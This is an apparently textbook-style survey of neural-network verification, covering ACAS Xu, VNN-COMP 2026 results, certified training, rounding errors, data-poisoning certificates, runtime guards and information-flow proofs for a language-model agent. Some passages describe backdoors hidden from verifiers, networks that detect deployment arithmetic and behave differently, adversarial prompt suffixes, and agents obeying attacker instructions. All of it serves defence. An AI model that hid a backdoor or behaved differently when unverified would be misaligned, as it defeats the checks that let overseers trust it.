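ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early prototype looked up the advisory in a table that took more than 2 GB of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft's positions and speeds, 300 neurons in six layers, five outputs that score the advisories, and about 13,000 weights. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

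In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a tool called Reluplex. One property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

The same properties are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. The competition applies four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 checks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. MathWorks' commercial software now includes a worked example of checking the networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark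 for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. Most of the failures are violations of the rule that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Breaking this rule would cause an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but poses little risk of collision.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. Suppose a system advises a left turn, then a right turn, then left again. Each turn might be a sensible way round the intruder, but together they cancel out and the aircraft flies straight on.

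Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole flights in 2022. They divided the possible positions and speeds into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft collide, and worked backwards to find which earlier cells could lead there under the networks' advisories. Whenever this reached a plausible starting position, they made the cells smaller and tried again. Eventually they found starting positions from which the original system, without any cells, flew into a collision. This happened even though their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

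The networks that had passed most of the single-decision checks were therefore unsafe in flight. The earlier proofs were correct, but nobody had shown that the properties they covered were enough to prevent collisions.

Researchers have since tried to prove properties of a network and the machine it controls together. One VNN-COMP benchmark poses this problem for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. Its designers trained a controller along with a function V that should decrease as the drone approaches a stable position. V serves the same purpose as the quadratic expression that Astrée uses for digital filters. If V falls at every step inside some region, the drone can't leave that region. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The combined network has only 275 parameters. A small neural network also stands in for the drone's physics, so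 the proofs apply to a real drone only if that network predicts the drone's motion accurately enough.

### Results of the 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN won again, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182, together 94% of the total. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

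| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
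| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, a classifier for full-size photographs, but left more than a third of the properties of the tiny transformers undecided. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, so most of the network's values barely change. Others cover all 150,528 colour values.

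SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries a linear relaxation, without any case-splitting. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. The gap indicates how much depends on case-splitting, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, so the 94% figure should not be taken as a success rate for networks in general. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the benchmarks. Some benchmarks are harder because they leave out properties that simple methods can prove, but all of them had to fit a fixed time budget.

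Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Not all the incorrect answers were false proofs. Agate gave 955 wrong results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox sometimes declares a property proved after searching many inputs without finding a violation, and its developer describes these results as unsound. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no incorrect answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

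### Training for provability

Networks trained in the ordinary way are often not robust, because changes too small for a person to notice can alter the label. Certified training tries to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. During training, the program computes interval bounds for a box of images around each example and adjusts the weights to improve the worst score the bounds allow. The resulting network tends to have tight intervals, so even a crude analysis can prove robustness.

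This severely constrains the network. A newer method, MTL-IBP, relaxes this constraint by combining two measures of error, one from interval bounds and the other from actual attacks on the network. Konstantin Kaulen, an organiser of VNN-COMP, trained six image classifiers this way, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. He then tried to verify each on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200 classes. A change of 8/255 means each colour value can move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

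| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

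Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ordinary networks reach more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so certified training lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points at 2/255 and nearly 40 at 8/255. Few people would deploy the 8/255 classifier, which mislabels more than four images in ten and has a certified accuracy of about a third.

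Verification has become a bottleneck. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, using about 35 days of computing time without reaching an answer. For changes of 2/255, the wider network looks less robust than the standard one, but 14.3% of its images are undecided, so it is unclear which is more robust.

### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture. Its central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of the pieces of the input. The weights depend on the input, so the network multiplies one uncertain quantity by another, which a ReLU network never does.

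If attention averages two values that are both 10, using weights that always add up to 1, the result is always 10. An analyser that tracks only the range of each weight, say 0.4 to 0.6, allows any result from 8 to 12. A domain that records the sum of the weights avoids this error, but a transformer has many such relations in every layer. Each operation also needs its own sound transfer function. Specialists usually derive these by hand, although researchers have begun to generate some with language models.

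The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties to be proved let each colour value change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200.

Another entrant, ACT, claimed proofs of all 200, but this result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers also warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier, because they removed the images for which they could find a counterexample.

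Verifiers can handle larger transformers when few inputs vary. One benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, but only five input numbers. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 properties. A language model's prompt contains far more information than five numbers.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a model that generates text. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the 200-property set. In September 2026, Hai Duong and colleagues proposed ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models.

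### The gap in scale

Much of the recent progress comes from better engineering. A general-purpose analyser repeatedly computes which neurons depend on which others, although this depends only on the network's architecture. Scepter, a tool built by Singh and colleagues, computes these dependencies once and generates a program specialised for that architecture. It completed a DeepPoly analysis of VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons. None of the other DeepPoly tools in the comparison analysed a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. Scepter also made case-splitting faster and proved 68 properties on which a competing tool timed out.

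An analysis can finish without proving the property in question. DeepPoly's bounds on a deep network may be finite and sound but far too wide to be useful, and a faster program computes the same bounds. Speed helps mainly by leaving time to split the problem into more cases, but each split can double the number of cases. Retraining changes the weights and so requires a new proof, although a verifier can sometimes reuse parts of the old one.

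Another approach, randomised smoothing, uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the winner. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% of test images this way on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, for changes of total length below 0.5. The method works for a network of any size, but the guarantee covers the voting procedure and not the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because the program estimates the vote from samples. Each classification requires many runs of the network.

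Developers can also keep the critical network small, as with ACAS Xu. This works when a few hundred neurons are enough for the task, but nobody has managed open-ended conversation with a network that small.

### No formula for a harmful answer

However fast a verifier runs, it needs a set of permitted outputs, ψ. An engineer can define ψ in one line for ACAS Xu, but nobody can define it for "the answer is not harmful", because harm depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what the reader does next. A list of forbidden sentences would miss paraphrases, and a rule broad enough to catch them all would also forbid harmless answers.

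Local robustness became the standard property for image classifiers largely because it is easy to state, but it only compares a network's output for one image with its output for a nearby image. Moving a camera slightly can change many colour values by more than 8/255, so robustness to small colour changes is little evidence of robustness to movement. One VNN-COMP benchmark specifies camera movements directly, though they are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, so some of the classifiers fail even at that scale.

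Verifiers can check some useful properties without a definition of harm. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Like noninterference, it compares two runs, and VNN-COMP's new specification language can express such comparisons. Five tools competed on a new set of 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and four refuted all 50.

The closest VNN-COMP benchmark for language is the pair of sentence classifiers in the table. One recognises questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies them. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. It misclassified at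 least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated and any others that fall inside the box, but a user can always phrase the question so that it falls outside. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the network that α,β-CROWN checked.

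A more ambitious reply is to let a second network define the specification. The image-generator benchmark works this way. A generator draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the request. By the same method, one could define a harmless answer as one that a trained classifier C scores below some limit t, and try to prove

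C(N(x)) ≤ t for every prompt x in X.

This statement is precise, so a verifier could in principle check it. But it only describes C's scores, so if C misjudges a harmful answer, the model can still give that answer even though the proof is valid. Instead of writing a specification, we now have to trust a second network, and nobody has a specification for that network either.

In some cases, a proof can build on a safety filter while assuming little about it. Attackers can sometimes hide a harmful prompt by adding a meaningless string of symbols to the end. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. The program removes the last token, or piece of text, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognises a harmful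 prompt, the program will also reject that prompt with up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the versions it checks is the harmful prompt itself.

This proof is two lines long and holds for a filter of any size. It does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even when nothing has been added, or attacks that rewrite the prompt instead of adding to it. A higher limit requires more checks, each of which could reject a harmless prompt.

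Statistical testing needs even fewer assumptions about the model. If someone draws 3,000 prompts at random from a source and a judge finds no harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers to prompts from that source is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random, and the test still requires someone to judge which answers are harmful.

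### Proofs for real numbers, programs with rounding

The calculations in this section have used exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a program that computes (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gets 0, while one that computes (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gets 1. A verifier that uses real numbers could correctly prove that a neuron with these three terms always outputs 1, yet the neuron would output 0 on a machine that adds them in the first order.

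In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited floating-point errors to find inputs that changed a network's answer where a verifier had declared it robust. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used large weights to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was exact in theory.

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity pointed out in 2025 that the resulting bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, which may differ from the output of the deployed program. Graphics processors can add the terms of a sum in different orders, and the result can depend on the order. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

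Astrée's treatment of filters suggests a reply, which is to include the program's rounding error in the bounds. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about

n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions. A neuron that adds 1,000 products with absolute values totalling 100 can be off by no more than about 0.006. For the neuron with the two huge terms, the allowance is about 36, so a verifier that includes it cannot prove that the output is positive and raises an alarm. The cost is precision, because the errors grow as they pass through many layers. In the competition report, the developers of the PyRAT verifier describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but do not extend the claim to graphics processors, which it uses for large networks.

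Networks that use only whole numbers avoid rounding, and the order of addition does not affect their sums as long as nothing overflows. But they are not necessarily easier to verify. The traffic-sign classifiers in VNN-COMP restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input x, which may be at most 1, and the property says that the output never exceeds 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance, 1.00005 would count as a permitted input and refute it. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be right. Since 2026, an input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of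 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how the software evaluates the network.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The solution is the same as in the kernel researchers' BCF and Keel: the verifier produces a proof that a small, independent program can check. Elboher and colleagues explain that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, whereas a proof that none exists has to cover every case the verifier split off. Such proofs can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

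In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed shortening proofs about a network by simplifying the network first. Suppose two neurons always have values between 0.9 and 1 and feed into the next neuron with weights 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5. The simplified network drops both neurons and adds the interval [4.5, 5] to the next neuron's bias. The full proof must show that the simplified network has the property and that its outputs include everything the original network can produce. Elboher and colleagues described the idea as work in progress and had not measured how much shorter the proofs become. The organisers of VNN-COMP name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, but in 2026 they still accepted a verifier's result that a property holds unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

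## Systems that keep learning after the proof

A spam filter that retrains every night on the day's mail has different weights each morning. The code that runs the network stays the same, so a fixed-code proof still holds, but a proof about the network's behaviour does not carry over. That proof concerns one set of weights θ,

N_θ(X) ⊆ ψ,

and training replaces θ with some θ′. For example, the small network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If an update changes the first neuron's weight from 1 to 1.01, the output for x = 1 becomes 1.01, and the property fails.

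Engineers can prove a property of the training algorithm that covers every θ′ it could produce. They can also verify each θ′ before using it, or leave the network unverified and prove that a fixed guard around it prevents the harm.

### Running the training algorithm on intervals

Training is a program that takes data and returns weights, so an abstract interpreter can run it on a description of many data sets at once. Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0. Each update moves w a fifth of the way towards a label y:

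w ← w − 0.2(w − y).

Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose we know only that each label lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

The update is the same as w ← 0.8w + 0.2y. If the interval for w has width d, this form gives a new width of 0.8d + 0.04. The width is 0.04 after the first update and 0.072 after the second, and it approaches 0.2 without exceeding it. The interval approaches [0.9, 1.1], which is exactly the range that w can reach.

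An analyser that works through the original formula term by term gets a different answer because it treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated. It computes an interval for w − y, multiplies it by 0.2 and subtracts the result from the interval for w, so the new width is 1.2d + 0.04.

| Updates | Width from 0.8w + 0.2y | Width term by term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.088 |
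| 10 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.20 | about 1,820 |

Both analyses are sound, but after 50 updates the second one is useless. Rewriting the formula solves the problem for one weight, but in a neural network each weight's update depends on all the other weights through many layers, and no simple rewriting removes the repetition.

### Abstract gradient training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to real networks to limit the effect of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters some of the training data. Its method, abstract gradient training, keeps an interval for every weight while the network trains. For each batch of data, it bounds the network's outputs for all weights in the intervals, then works backwards through the layers to bound each weight's gradient, which determines the weight's update.

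Next, it accounts for the attacker, who may alter up to n items in the batch. For each weight, the method assumes that the attacker picks the n items that do the most damage. This is sound but pessimistic, because a real attacker has to pick the same n items for all the weights. Finally, the method updates the interval for each weight. With learning rate α and gradient bounds g_L and g_U, the update is

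[w_L, w_U] ← [w_L − α·g_U, w_U − α·g_L].

The width grows by α(g_U − g_L), so it cannot shrink. Real training often brings different starting weights closer together, as it does in the one-weight example, but this analysis cannot represent that. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary items, the gradients could be arbitrarily large, so the training program must clip each gradient to lie between −κ and κ. Suppose κ is 1 and the attacker replaces 10 items in a batch of 10,000. Each replacement changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so the average changes by at most 0.002. For the same number of replacements, this limit is smaller in a larger batch.

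After training, the method bounds the network's output on a test input for all weights in the final intervals. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. The whole process usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

### What the certificates cover

On household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues bounded the prediction error of a network with 50 hidden neurons even if an attacker altered every training item, provided each alteration was small. Larger networks gave looser bounds. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster but also loosened the bounds faster.

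Researchers started with a network trained on retinal scans and retrained only its last layer to recognise a rare condition. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the condition. If an attacker could mislabel about 600 of those 3,000, the accuracy the researchers could certify fell to that of the network before retraining, so they could no longer prove that the retraining had helped. They also retrained the final layers of a network that steers a car from camera images, and the error bound again grew with the number of mislabelled images.

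Recognising handwritten digits was harder, because the interval bounds are loose when there are many classes. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020. DPA splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A mislabelled item can affect only one model, so it reduces the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the winner leads by 1,000 votes, 499 mislabelled items cannot change the result.

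DPA gave stronger guarantees than abstract gradient training in every digit test. It needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, whereas abstract gradient training took a few seconds. Still, the DPA results show, as Native Client did, that changing a program to make it easy to verify can work better than analysing the original.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) measures how much precision the intervals lose. Its test case is a model with ten weights, trained on 128 points, under the assumption that an attacker could flip one label. The paper compares intervals with exact constraints given to an optimisation solver, which could treat several batches as one problem or reduce the result to intervals after each batch.

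| Method | Batches analysed together | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | about 5 min |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | about 15 h |
| Exact constraints | all 14 | 15.3 | 54 min |

The researchers also trained the model on every possible single flip and confirmed that the last row is exact for each weight. The interval method's total is therefore 22 times too wide after only 14 updates of a tiny model. Even exact constraints remove little of this excess width if the solver handles one batch at a time, because reducing each result to intervals discards the relations between the weights.

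*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attack, all of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving this problem finds the worst possible attack and proves that it is the worst. So far, this works only for small linear models.

### Poisoned decision trees

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, analysed a simpler kind of learner. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and the training algorithm picks the questions that best separate the classes. Their tool, Antidote, assumes that an attacker contributed up to n of the training items but that nobody knows which ones. The clean data set could then be any version of the training set T with at most n items removed. Antidote represents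 all these data sets by the pair ⟨T, n⟩:

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

In one example, the training set T has 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best question for splitting them is whether a number is at most 10. Nine numbers are, and seven of those are white, so the tree labels the number 5 white with probability 7/9. If up to two items are poisoned and we remove them, the same question is still a best choice. The probability of white is lowest, 5/7, when two of the seven white items are removed, and highest, 1, when the two black items among the nine are removed. White is always more likely than black, so the prediction is robust. Checking this by brute force would mean training 92 trees.

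Antidote also saves work by following only the path that the given input takes through the tree. Its main difficulty comes when several questions could be the best one, because joining the resulting data sets into a single pair can lose a lot of precision. In one example, two sets that each allow one missing item join into a set that allows five. A second version of Antidote therefore keeps the cases separate, which is more precise but needs more time and memory.

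Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on data about flowers, breast tumours and handwritten digits. The largest test used 13,007 images to train decision trees to tell ones from sevens. With trees of depth 2, meaning two questions per path, Antidote proved 38 of 100 test digits robust to 64 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training data. Each proof covered more than 10^174 possible clean data sets and took about 13 minutes on average.

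Antidote proves fewer predictions as the trees get deeper. On black-and-white versions of the digits, with trees of depth 3 and 64 poisoned images, it proved 52 of the 100 predictions when it kept cases separate and 15 when it joined them. At depth 4 with 128 poisoned images, it always ran out of time when it kept cases separate, and it proved one prediction when it joined them. The average time for a single tree with 64 poisoned images rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4, and practical systems often combine hundreds of trees.

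### Data that does not exist yet

Both methods start from an existing data set and analyze how the model would differ if part of that data were different. Antidote considers only the removal of existing items. Abstract gradient training also assumes fixed starting weights, a fixed order of the data and fixed training settings. These guarantees about a finished model are useful, and they also cover requests to delete personal data. If the analysis shows that removing any n items would leave a prediction unchanged, the operator can keep using that prediction while fewer than n people have asked for deletion.

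A system that keeps learning will train on data that nobody has seen yet. For a proof to cover that data in advance, the analyst must describe a set that contains all of it, such as the labels between 0.9 and 1.1 in the one-weight example. This is reasonable for readings from a thermometer with a known range, but much harder for the mail a spam filter will receive, because spammers choose some of it.

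Clipping gradients limits how far each weight can move, whatever the data. If every gradient is clipped to between −κ and κ, a weight can move by at most αTκ in T updates, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.001 and κ = 1, ten updates move each weight by at most 0.01. But if a neuron has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, its output could still change by up to 10, which is usually too much for a proof about the original network to still hold.

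### Verifying each update and reusing the old proof

The operator can instead keep the old weights in use until a verifier has approved the new ones. This requires no assumptions about the training data or even the training algorithm, because the verifier examines only the new weights. Each new version of an agent that rewrites its own code can be checked in the same way.

Verifying the system again after every update can take too long. In the certified-training experiments described earlier, a verifier could spend 1,000 seconds on one image without reaching an answer. If updates arrive every minute and each must be verified before use, the system may never use most of them. Updates are often small, though, so researchers have tried to reuse parts of the previous proof.

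*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the case splits from the original network's branch-and-bound verification. The two cases of each split cover every possibility whatever the weights are, so the old tree of cases also validly divides the problem for the updated network. The verifier only has to compute new bounds for the final cases and split further where a bound is no longer good enough.

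An old tree with 1,000 final cases has 1,999 nodes, so starting with the final cases skips about half the work. To save more, Ugare and colleagues modify the old tree before reusing it, and choose new splits by how well similar ones worked in the old proof. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one.

Other parts of a proof cannot be reused after an update. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses facts of the form "these neurons cannot all be active at once", which let a verifier skip many cases. These facts depend on the network's weights, so the method applies to a series of questions about one fixed network. After an update, the verifier would have to prove them again.

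If an update changes only the last layer, the old bounds on all the earlier layers remain valid, but ordinary training changes every layer. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) studies verification during operation, and later researchers describe its method as handling relatively small networks with changes to the last layer.

### When sharing proofs costs more than it saves

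*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examines how often reusing proofs as templates helps. A template is a box of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right answer. If the bounds for a new question fit inside the box, the verifier can stop there.

Suppose the network has L layers, the template sits after layer k, and a fraction ρ of the questions fit inside it. If creating and checking templates adds a fraction c to the ordinary running time, the speed-up is

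1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

With seven layers, a template after layer 2 and c = 0.1, the verifier runs about 1.5 times as fast if 60% of the questions fit the template, and about 9% slower if none do.

Das and colleagues tested 750,000 verification questions per network, each about changing a different group of pixels in one of ten images. An existing strategy that used one template at each of two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. Networks trained for provability benefited most. On ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, no question fit a template.

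They traced much of this to unstable neurons, whose input could be positive or negative. A template that covers many questions must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If different questions make different neurons unstable, the template becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and uses templates only where they are likely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy.

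These experiments reuse proofs across questions about an unchanged network, so they don't measure what happens after an update. Updates should make reuse harder, because a template is valid only while all the layers after it stay the same. Das and colleagues point out that a change to ordinary software usually affects a small part of the code, while an update to a network modifies weights across many layers. The modest gains from proof reuse give little reason to expect that it will let verification keep up with continuous training of large networks.

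### A fixed guard around the learner

The remaining option is to leave the network unverified and have a small fixed program check each action it proposes, replacing any that could lead to harm. Lui Sha described an early design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over when the system approaches the edge of its safe region. Aviation engineers call the approach run-time assurance. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues applied a similar idea, called shielding, to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

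Suppose a network controls a car driving towards a wall, and the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second. From speed v, the car needs at most v²/10 metres to stop. The guard maintains the invariant

v²/10 ≤ distance to the wall.

Every tenth of a second, the guard computes where the proposed action could lead. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² until the next check would bring it 1.01 metres closer to the wall and raise its speed to 10.2 m/s, at which it needs 10.40 metres to stop. The guard therefore permits this acceleration only if the wall is at least 11.41 metres away, and otherwise brakes fully. A permitted action preserves the invariant because the guard has already checked that the car will still have room to stop. Braking preserves it too, because each metre travelled under full braking shortens the stopping distance by at least a metre. By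 induction, the car never hits the wall.

This proof does not use the network's weights, so it holds before, during and after any amount of training. It also covers whole journeys, whereas the proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks covered only single decisions.

For more complicated systems, a program can compute the safe region. It starts with all the states that are not harmful, removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the region, and repeats this until no such state remains. If the program over-approximates where each action can lead, it may remove some safe states but never keeps an unsafe one. The guard will then sometimes intervene unnecessarily, which is equivalent to a false alarm.

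### What a guard needs

A guard needs a correct model of the environment. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs nearly 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The guard would let it get as close as 10 metres to the wall before braking, and the car would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s. Designing for wet roads avoids this crash, but the car must then keep a longer distance on dry days too. The guard also needs accurate measurements of speed and distance. If another neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the proof depends on that network, and retraining it brings back the original problem.

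The guard also needs a safe fallback action. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so its guard needs a manoeuvre that is safe from every state in the region. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It guards against mistakes by a human pilot, who, like a learning algorithm, cannot be verified.

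The learner must not be able to change the guard or its model. The guard prevents only the harms described in its specification. It does not ensure that the system is useful, since a car that never moves also satisfies the invariant.

### Assumptions about future data

| Approach | Assumption about future training data | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the training algorithm | it lies in a set described in advance | starting weights, data order and settings are fixed |
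| Verify each update | none | the specification covers the inputs that matter |
| Fixed guard | none | the environment stays within the model |

Verifying each update requires no assumptions about the training data, but the specification can still become outdated. For example, images from a hospital's new scanner may lie outside every region that a robustness proof covers, and the updated network can still pass every check. Someone has to revise the specification as the inputs change.

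A guard is the best choice for a machine with well-understood physics and a safe fallback, because the guard's proof doesn't weaken as training continues and doesn't depend on the network's size. It is less useful for a network that classifies tumours, because the guard would have to recognise a wrong diagnosis to replace it, and a simple program that could do this reliably would make the network unnecessary. Here the practical choice is to freeze the weights between updates and verify each new version, even though the properties that verifiers can check guarantee much less than a correct diagnosis.

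## Agent programs built around a language model

A fixed guard removes the need to know how a network behaves, and the same approach works for language-model agents. An agent is a program that sends text to a model, reads the reply as a request to use some tool, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. Nobody can prove what a large model will write, but the program around it is ordinary code. An analyser can treat the model's reply like user input and assume it could be anything. Any property it proves this way holds for every model, including one that follows an attacker's instructions.

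### An agent that reads files and sends mail

This agent has two tools, a file reader and a mail sender:

```
history = [task]
private = False
steps = 0
while steps < 20:
    steps = steps + 1
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    tool, arg = parse(reply)
    if tool == "read":
        if is_private(arg):
            private = True
        history.append(read_file(arg))
    elif tool == "mail" and not private:
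        send_mail(arg)
    elif tool == "done":
        break
```

Suppose `parse` turns any string into a tool name and an argument without crashing. The analyser then has no information about the values of `tool` and `arg`, but it can still bound `steps`, which starts at 0, grows by 1 each round and never exceeds 20. Each round makes at most one tool call, so the agent makes at most 20 calls, whatever the model outputs. This does not bound the running time, because a single call could hang.

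The analyser can also prove that nothing flows from private files to outgoing mail. The invariant is that if `private` is false, nothing in `history` depends on the contents of a private file. This is true at the start if the task contains no private text. Reading a private file sets `private` to true, and nothing sets it back. The program sends mail only while `private` is false, so `history` contains no private text when the model writes a mail that is sent. Proving this requires a domain that records what a Boolean variable implies about other data, much as Astrée does for stored test results. The proof also assumes that the model's reply depends only on `history` and chance. If the company that runs the model added text from earlier conversations to its input, private text could reach a mail.

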